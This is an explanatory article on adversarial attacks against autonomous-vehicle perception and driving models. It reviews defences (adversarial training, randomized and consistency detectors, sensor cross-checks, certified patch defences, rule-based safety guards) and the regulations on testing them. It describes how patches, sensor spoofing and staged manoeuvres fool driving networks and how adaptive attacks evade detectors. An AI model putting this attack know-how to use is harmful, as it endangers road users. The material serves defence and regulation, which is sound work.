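The average of 50 failures a day also doesn't show how they might be spread across days. If each car failed independently, there would be between 36 and 64 failures on nearly every day. But the cars share their software and mostly the same sensors, so whatever makes one fail is likely to affect the next. In the extreme case, the pattern fools every car when the sun is at a certain angle under a clear sky, and none at other times. If those conditions held all day on one day in twenty, there would be 1,000 failures on that day and none on the other 19, and the average would still be 50.

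Waymo's recalls include milder cases of correlated failure. Seven cars entered roadworks on the same day, and two hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. Emergency services and traffic controllers plan for crashes spread out over time and place, but correlated failures could disable many cars at once.

### Is anyone likely to do it?

Unusual natural situations appear to be a greater danger at present than designed attacks. The pickup, the school buses, the roadworks and the flood all led driverless cars to act dangerously on public roads, and no designed pattern is known to have done so. Such situations will keep arising as fleets grow, even if no one tries to attack the cars, so a developer with limited time could reasonably address them first.

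The people who interfere with robotaxis now also have little reason to use adversarial patterns, because simpler sabotage works. Their known aims are protest, amusement, anger and harassment, and a cone or a person in the road serves all of these. An optimised patch takes technical skill and may not transfer to closed software. Many pranksters also want an audience and post videos of what they do, whereas a patch works best if nobody notices it.

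This reasoning covers only people who want to stop a car, annoy its owner or damage it. A cone keeps a car still, so it is no use to someone who wants the car to drive through a stop sign or brake on a motorway. An attacker could cause similar harm by ramming the car, but would risk injury, being filmed by its cameras and being sued. A pattern left by the road could make the car run the sign or brake while the attacker was miles away. An extortionist or a hostile state might value that, and could better afford the research. There is no public sign that either has tried, but past pranks are a poor guide to what such an attacker would do.

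Someone who learns of a natural blind spot can also exploit it by recreating the situation. Until Waymo updated its software, someone with no knowledge of neural networks could probably have caused more collisions by towing that pickup around Phoenix. Repairing natural faults quickly therefore removes some of an attacker's easiest options. It does nothing about triggers that never occur by chance, and nobody can tell from a fleet's mileage how many of those there are.

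## Defences tested on driving systems, and the proof that approval rules require

Crash statistics and recalls cannot reveal situations a fleet has never encountered, so manufacturers have to search for those situations or build cars that can handle them. As defences, researchers have trained driving models on attacks, added detectors that raise an alarm, cross-checked sensor readings, proved that a small patch cannot change a model's output, and let simple rules override the network.

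Retraining the Go programs stopped each fixed attack with little computation, but the retrained programs usually lost again once an adversary trained against them. This suggests that a driving defence tested only against fixed attacks has yet to face the harder test, an adversary trained against that defence.

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a system while it is learning so that it can cope with attacks later. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a simulated car turning left across oncoming traffic. The car's network received the car's speed and heading, and the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles. A second network, the adversary, altered those numbers slightly to make the car accelerate or brake at the wrong moment.

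Earlier work had often rewarded the adversary for lowering the car's total reward, which also counts things like speed and comfort. An adversary could then succeed by making the ride slow. Fan and colleagues rewarded theirs only for collisions and let it plan over many steps. They also put two limits on the car's policy $\pi$ during training:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{adv}(o,\pi(o))\big]\le\epsilon_1,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\pi(o)-\pi(o')\rVert^2\big]\le\epsilon_2$$

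Here $o$ is the true observation, $o'$ the altered one, and $Q^{adv}$ the adversary's estimate of how likely an action is to end in a collision. The left-hand limit keeps the car safe when nobody is attacking, since a car trained only under attack can learn to misread a normal scene. The right-hand limit keeps the car's actions similar whether or not the observation has been altered.

The table shows how often the car completed the turn without a collision, in percent, as the permitted alteration grew.

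| Training method | No attack | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (SAC) | 100 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| Best earlier robust method | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| Fan and colleagues' method | 100 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

The improvement over ordinary training is very large, but the two robust methods did better with alterations of up to 0.05 than with alterations of up to 0.03. Every alteration allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05, so the best attack on a given car cannot be weaker at the larger limit. Unless the cars differed between the columns, the attack at 0.05 was some way short of the worst case. The paper also doesn't report training a new adversary against the finished car, the step that defeated the Go repairs. To carry out the attack, someone would have to change numbers inside the car's computer.

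In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) used dangerous manoeuvres by another car, which an attacker could stage on a road, as training data. They first examined why two end-to-end planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, crashed in a closed-loop test with realistic images. In about 96 percent of the crashes, the planner had detected the other vehicle but still drove into it, so better detection alone would have prevented few of them. Nobody tampered with the images, so the test doesn't measure the effect of adversarial patches.

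Seyam and colleagues copied the planner's decision layers and fed them a top-down view of the road, because searching for bad manoeuvres against the full planner would have meant producing new video at every step, at about 1.4 GPU-hours a scene. They then searched for movements by a nearby car that would bring it into the planner's path. For each attack they calculated possible escape routes, and they discarded the attack if none cleared the other car by 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay. This removed 15 percent of the attacks and avoids the main weakness of the earlier tests on UniAD and VAD, where some crashes may have been unavoidable.

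The retraining used only 50 scenes per planner. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0 to 12.2 percent and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5 to 19.2 percent, with little change in normal driving. The scenes worked best on the planner they were made for. When DiffusionDrive trained on SparseDrive's scenes, its collision rate fell only to 30.8 percent, and with hand-scripted scenes it fell only to 34.3 percent. A manufacturer therefore probably has to attack its own system rather than rely on a shared library of dangerous scenes.

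Seyam and colleagues did not report a second search against the retrained planners, although the first had taken only about 30 GPU-hours per planner. A second search would have shown whether the planners had learned to handle hostile drivers in general or only the kinds in the 50 scenes. The researchers' copy of the decision layers predicted only a little over half of the real planners' collisions on recorded drives, so the first search had probably missed some weaknesses.

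*CounterPlay* retries failed self-play drives from an earlier point, with no attacker involved. It accepts a new attempt only if the car reaches its goal, no other vehicle does worse, and the attempt succeeds again with fresh random numbers. On the 1,000 most interactive test scenes, it fixed 45.9 percent of the cases in which the original policy had run out of time, compared with 4.9 percent for the same amount of further self-play. However, the new policy failed about one in twenty of the tasks that the original had completed, slightly more than after ordinary further training.

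The method can only repair failures that occur in self-play, and KataGo's ring weakness almost never occurred there. The test of the method also included no adaptive attacker.

### A detector that keeps changing

An attacker who optimises a patch against a particular detector needs that detector to stay the same. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes the detector for every camera image, using a small network that turns random numbers into adjustments to the detector's weights. This produces ten slightly different detectors per image, each with its own shuffled version of the image, and the system combines their answers. AdROD trains only on ordinary pictures, so its training does not require knowledge of the attack.

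The table compares AdROD with a detector trained on patched stop signs. Each figure is the percentage of images in which a digitally added patch made the detector miss, mislabel or misplace the object.

| Patched object | No defence | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Person | 68.5 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
| Traffic light | 72.9 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| Car | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |

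Training on stop signs with adversarial patches helped systems detect patched stop signs but barely helped them detect people. Similarly, learning to handle some ring-shaped groups of stones did little to help Go programs handle others.

AdROD is also one of the few defences tested against an adaptive attack. The attacker knew the whole design, including the network that generates the detectors, and lacked only the random numbers drawn on the road. Patches optimised with varying amounts of this knowledge succeeded in 15 to 26 percent of images, compared with 19.5 percent for the ordinary patch. The attacker needs one patch that works on many detectors, which is hard to make. Patches built against ten sampled detectors succeeded only 22 to 33 percent of the time, even on the undefended detector. Because the detector changes with every image, its mistakes should also be less alike from one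 image to the next, which makes it harder to hide a sign throughout a car's approach.

The defence did much better than the Go repairs, though its own designers ran the attacks. Go adversaries that seemed to have stopped improving sometimes succeeded after much more training, and nobody has tried that against this defence.

In outdoor tests, a camera on a vehicle approached a real stop sign with a printed patch on it from 20 metres away. The AdROD defence cut the patch's average success rate to 2.5 percent. The improvement was smaller with a different camera on a car travelling at 20 km/h: the rate fell from 72–76 percent to 22–31 percent.

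Running ten detectors also cut the rate on a computer of the kind used in vehicles from 66.9 images a second to 5.4, so a car at 50 km/h would travel about 2.6 metres between images. Wu and colleagues therefore built a faster version that starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly vanishes. It ran at 13.9 images a second under attack and at nearly full speed otherwise, and it let through 5.8 percent of the outdoor attacks. The tracker had already picked up the sign in that test because the patch did not work beyond 12 metres. A patch that hid the sign from the moment it came into view would never set off the defence.

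### Raising the alarm

A detector of attacks leaves the driving model alone and watches its inputs. Sahu and colleagues first measured how much damage there was to prevent. They drove two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, along a 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator and disturbed only the camera images. One attack imitates sound waves that upset a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. Another adds faint patterns that look like objects to a detector, and the third imitates electromagnetic interference. The driving scores for the blur attack were:

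| Images blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Blurring every 11th image affected roughly two images a second, and the lidar worked normally. The results for the other attacks were erratic. With medium interference, Transfuser scored 100 when every fourth image was affected and 21.6 when only every 11th was. On a single route, hitting one vehicle cuts the score by 40 percent, so only large drops mean much.

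The AD² detector compares the overlapping views of three cameras with one another and with those from the previous moment. It has 1.1 million weights and takes 0.16 milliseconds per check. On 4,450 test examples from a route it had not trained on, it made no mistakes in detecting attacks or in identifying which of the three attack types was used.

The detector had been trained on those same three attacks. Two methods that learned only what normal images look like classified about 40 percent of the examples correctly, which suggests that recognising an unfamiliar attack is much harder. Sahu and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know about the detector. They argue that evading it would take extremely precise sound or radio signals. That is plausible for blur and interference but less so for the faint patterns, because anyone who can add those can already change individual pixels.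 They cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner got past ten detectors of adversarial inputs.

False alarms matter as much as missed attacks. AD² raised none on 1,780 normal examples, so by the rule of three its true false alarm rate is probably below 0.17 percent. A car that checks 20 images a second makes 72,000 checks an hour, and a rate just under that bound would produce around 120 false alarms an hour. Showing that false alarms are rare enough for a car to act on its alarms would take a test thousands of times larger.

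The car also has to respond to the alarm. Sahu and colleagues suggest handing over to a backup controller that parks safely, but leave this for later work. With such a controller, an attacker could make a robotaxi stop in a tunnel just by setting off the alarm.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) runs two vision models on the same picture, one that draws boxes around objects and one that traces their outlines, and flags a possible attack when they disagree. It does not train on known attacks. An attacker who knew about both models could try to fool them in the same way, so the method also needs to be tested against adaptive attacks.

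### Comparing sensors and maps

Cross-checking applies the same idea to separate sources of information. For example, lidar can expose a flat poster, and a map can expose a fake speed limit. A car that remembers signs does something similar by accident, because it combines the current image with earlier ones.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a disagreement between camera and radar shows that something is wrong, but not always which sensor is at fault. It suggests estimating each sensor's reliability separately and checking which one still fits what the car detected a moment earlier. An attacker who fools one sensor can make the car stop unnecessarily if it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, or can hide a real obstacle if it brakes only when both do. With a majority vote among three sensors, the attacker has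 to fool two, provided that all three can detect the object.

Adaptive attacks can defeat cross-checking between sensors. The frustum attack adds false lidar points that agree with the camera image, and *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) coordinates false signals to both sensors. Cross-checking makes an attack on a moving car more difficult and expensive, but an attacker who knows about the check can plan for it.

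### A guarantee against one small patch

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer, even if the attacker adapts to the defence. Its usefulness depends on how wide that limit is and how many inputs the proof covers. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied an existing method called PatchCleanser to photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign.

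The method hides parts of the picture. It uses 36 square masks, placed so that at least one of them completely covers a patch wherever the patch may be, and it works in three steps:

1. The classifier reads the sign 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, that is the result.
2. If they disagree, the method takes each minority answer and adds every other mask on top of the one that produced it. If the answer never changes, it becomes the result.
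3. Otherwise the majority answer stands.

Suppose the classifier would read the unpatched sign correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask alone, and someone then adds a patch. The mask that covers the patch gives the right answer, because the masked picture is the same with or without the patch. A unanimous vote must therefore be right. If the right answer is in the minority, it survives every second mask and wins in step 2. A wrong minority answer fails in step 2 because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right answer, so the correct label wins in every case.

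The guarantee is that if all 666 combinations of masks give the correct label on the clean image, no single square patch covering up to 2.4 percent of the image can change the result, wherever it is placed and whatever it shows. On a sign 60 cm wide that fills the picture, such a patch would be about 9 cm across. McAfee's two-inch strip of tape would fit inside that square, but the several stickers that Eykholt and colleagues spread over a stop sign would not.

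With normally trained classifiers, the method could certify at most 4.8 percent of test images, and with one of them it could certify none of 651 speed-limit signs. A mask big enough to cover the patch also covers the digits, and a 30 sign without its digits looks like a 50 or an 80. Saxena and colleagues raised the certified share to 60.0 percent by training the classifier on images with pairs of masks added, mostly near the centre.

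The proof does not cover the other 40 percent of signs, which may or may not resist an attack. A car could not tell whether a sign was covered, because the certificate refers to the clean image and the car may be looking at a patched one. The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered signs, from 99.2 percent for an ordinary classifier to 93.7 percent, and may need to read each sign up to 666 times. The experiment used 2,000 digital images that already showed a sign, so it did not test the earlier step of finding the sign in a street scene.

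### Rules that can overrule the network

Bouzidi and colleagues attacked planners that had no check between the network's choice of path and the wheels, and they recommend adding one. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built such a check for a trained end-to-end model that uses cameras, lidar and radar, without changing the model. Just before a command reaches the car, five written rules set limits on accelerating, braking and steering. If the command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest command within the limits.

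The most important rule concerns obstacles on the path the model intends to follow. For a stationary obstacle, or one moving the same way as the car, the required gap is

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_{\text{car}}^2}{2a_{\text{car}}}-\frac{v_{\text{obs}}^2}{2a_{\text{obs}}}+v_{\text{car}}\,\delta$$

where $v$ is speed, $a$ is an assumed rate of braking and $\delta$ is the delay before the brakes respond. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a parked truck, braking at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, needs about 17 metres. If the gap is getting too small, the guard brakes whatever the network has decided. The other rules cover the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians about to cross, and steering too sharply for the speed.

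On simulated routes full of rare situations, the guard raised the model's success rate by 15 percent and cut the most serious collisions by up to 53 percent, with no loss in overall driving score. These situations were not attacks, so the guard has not been tested against fixed or adaptive adversarial inputs.

The guard's design gives some idea of how it would do. Its obstacle rule also uses radar, which detects solid objects without having to recognise them. If a patch hid a truck from the cameras, the radar would still detect it, and the guard should still brake. The red-light rule relies on the network's own reading of the scene, so an attack on the cameras could defeat both the network and the rule. None of the five rules covers stop signs or being led to the wrong destination, so JackZebra, the screen that steers the car behind it, could probably work without breaking any of them.

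The most durable repair in Go was also a rule, which barred KataGo from passing too early. It worked because people could say exactly what KataGo must not do. A rule against driving into a solid object in the car's path is nearly as clear. A rule for ignoring misleading road signs would be as hard to write as a rule for ring-shaped groups in Go.

Rules also have drawbacks. Interfuser, one of the models in the AD² tests, has a built-in safety controller, which probably explains why it withstood most attacks better than Transfuser. But even without an attack, it drove so cautiously and stopped needlessly so often that it ran out of time after 74 percent of the route. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that filters of this kind can hide a planner's weaknesses from its developers, and can cause deadlock or abrupt manoeuvres. *Argus* (2025) tries to limit the interference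 by taking control only when it detects a hazard, then handing control back.

Driving models that accept spoken or written instructions need to recognise when following one would be unsafe. In modular systems, a rule-based planner handled this. If the instruction was "turn left", the planner waited for the pedestrians to cross. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeDriveVLA* that end-to-end models have to learn this judgment from examples, and that such models are already reaching customers, for instance in cars from the Chinese maker Li Auto. Before choosing an action, their own model outputs whether it will follow the instruction, follow it cautiously or override it. On 150 simulated routes with instructions that were unsafe when given, it had 38 collisions, compared with 60 for the best version of SimLingo. However, the same network reads the camera images and decides whether to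 override, so the decision is not an independent check.

### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification goes further than certification against patches because it proves that a network obeys a stated rule for every input in a range, without starting from a particular image. In the standard example, from aviation, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined 45 small networks designed for a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Each network takes in five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice. The researchers proved, for example, that the networks they checked never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. The method also found an input that broke a different rule, a result that is just as useful to an engineer.

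Each of those networks has about 13,000 weights, while DiffusionDrive has 92 million. The rules are also harder to define for a network that reads camera images. The rule about aircraft refers to the same five numbers that the network receives, but a rule such as "always brake for a pedestrian" would need a mathematical definition of every set of pixels that shows a pedestrian, and nobody has one. Formal proof is therefore much more practical for a small planner that receives positions and speeds, or for a safety layer like the five rules, than for a camera network. Such a proof would still assume that the positions are correct, and an attack on perception can make them wrong.

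### What manufacturers have to show

Approval rules mostly require manufacturers to show that they follow a sound process, and let them choose the tests. UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, and is also used in other countries, including Japan. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber risks. For each type of vehicle, it must also assess the threats, protect against them, and test that the protection works. The regulation's list of threats consists largely of break-ins to software, communications and data, but it includes interference with sensors. An inspector could therefore ask about patches or false lidar echoes, but the regulation doesn't specify a test for them or a result that a car must achieve.

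ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard that manufacturers commonly use to meet the regulation, explains how to rate each threat by the harm it could do and how feasible the attack is. Feasibility depends on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment an attacker would need. A manufacturer could cite the rooftop tests, where published patches worked only 6.67 percent of the time, to rate sign attacks as unlikely. Someone who assumed a patient attacker with a car of the same model could rate them much higher. The standard allows either rating if the manufacturer can justify it.

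ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that mistakes a picture on a van for a real person. Developers following it identify known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable, which is close to a search for blind spots. But the standard leaves deliberate attacks to the cybersecurity rules, so the same weakness in a network can fall under one standard if it shows up by chance and under another if someone exploits it. Each company decides whether the teams working on the two standards share their findings.

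ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to machine learning. It covers how to set safety requirements for a model and its training data, and how to argue that the model meets them. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, calls for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. Neither document sets a pass mark. A safety case can include results from adaptive attacks, and a critical reader can object if it doesn't, but companies seldom publish the whole case.

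### Whether any approval requires an attack

The United States does not require federal approval of driving software before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall afterwards, as it has with Waymo. States decide whether companies may run robotaxis. California, for example, has required companies to certify that their driverless cars meet industry standards for resisting cyberattacks, so those standards determine what is tested.

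In the European Union, authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale. Rules from 2022 let them approve fully automated vehicles in small series after examining the manufacturer's safety case and running their own tests. The UN's vehicle forum has prepared similar rules for worldwide use, with a vote scheduled for June 2026. The proposed rules combine a safety case, an audit of the company, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring in service. They cover a wide range of traffic scenarios, which can include another driver cutting in, but do not require tests against an opponent that learns the car's weaknesses.

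The most explicit demand is in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which says that high-risk AI systems must, where appropriate, have measures against inputs designed to make a model fail. The article does not apply directly to cars because they have their own approval law, but under the Act the European Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

A regulator that wanted to require such tests could build on existing work. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that connects the CARLA simulator to real vehicles. It includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks and supports five commercial cars, among them the Tesla Model 3 and the Xiaomi SU7. The paper gives no results for any of the cars.

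If the rules required a fixed list of 33 attacks, manufacturers could pass by training against that list. A useful requirement would have to let testers develop new attacks against the finished car, and specify what they know and how much computation they may use. Testers would also have to repeat the work after major software updates, since a new version may have new weaknesses.
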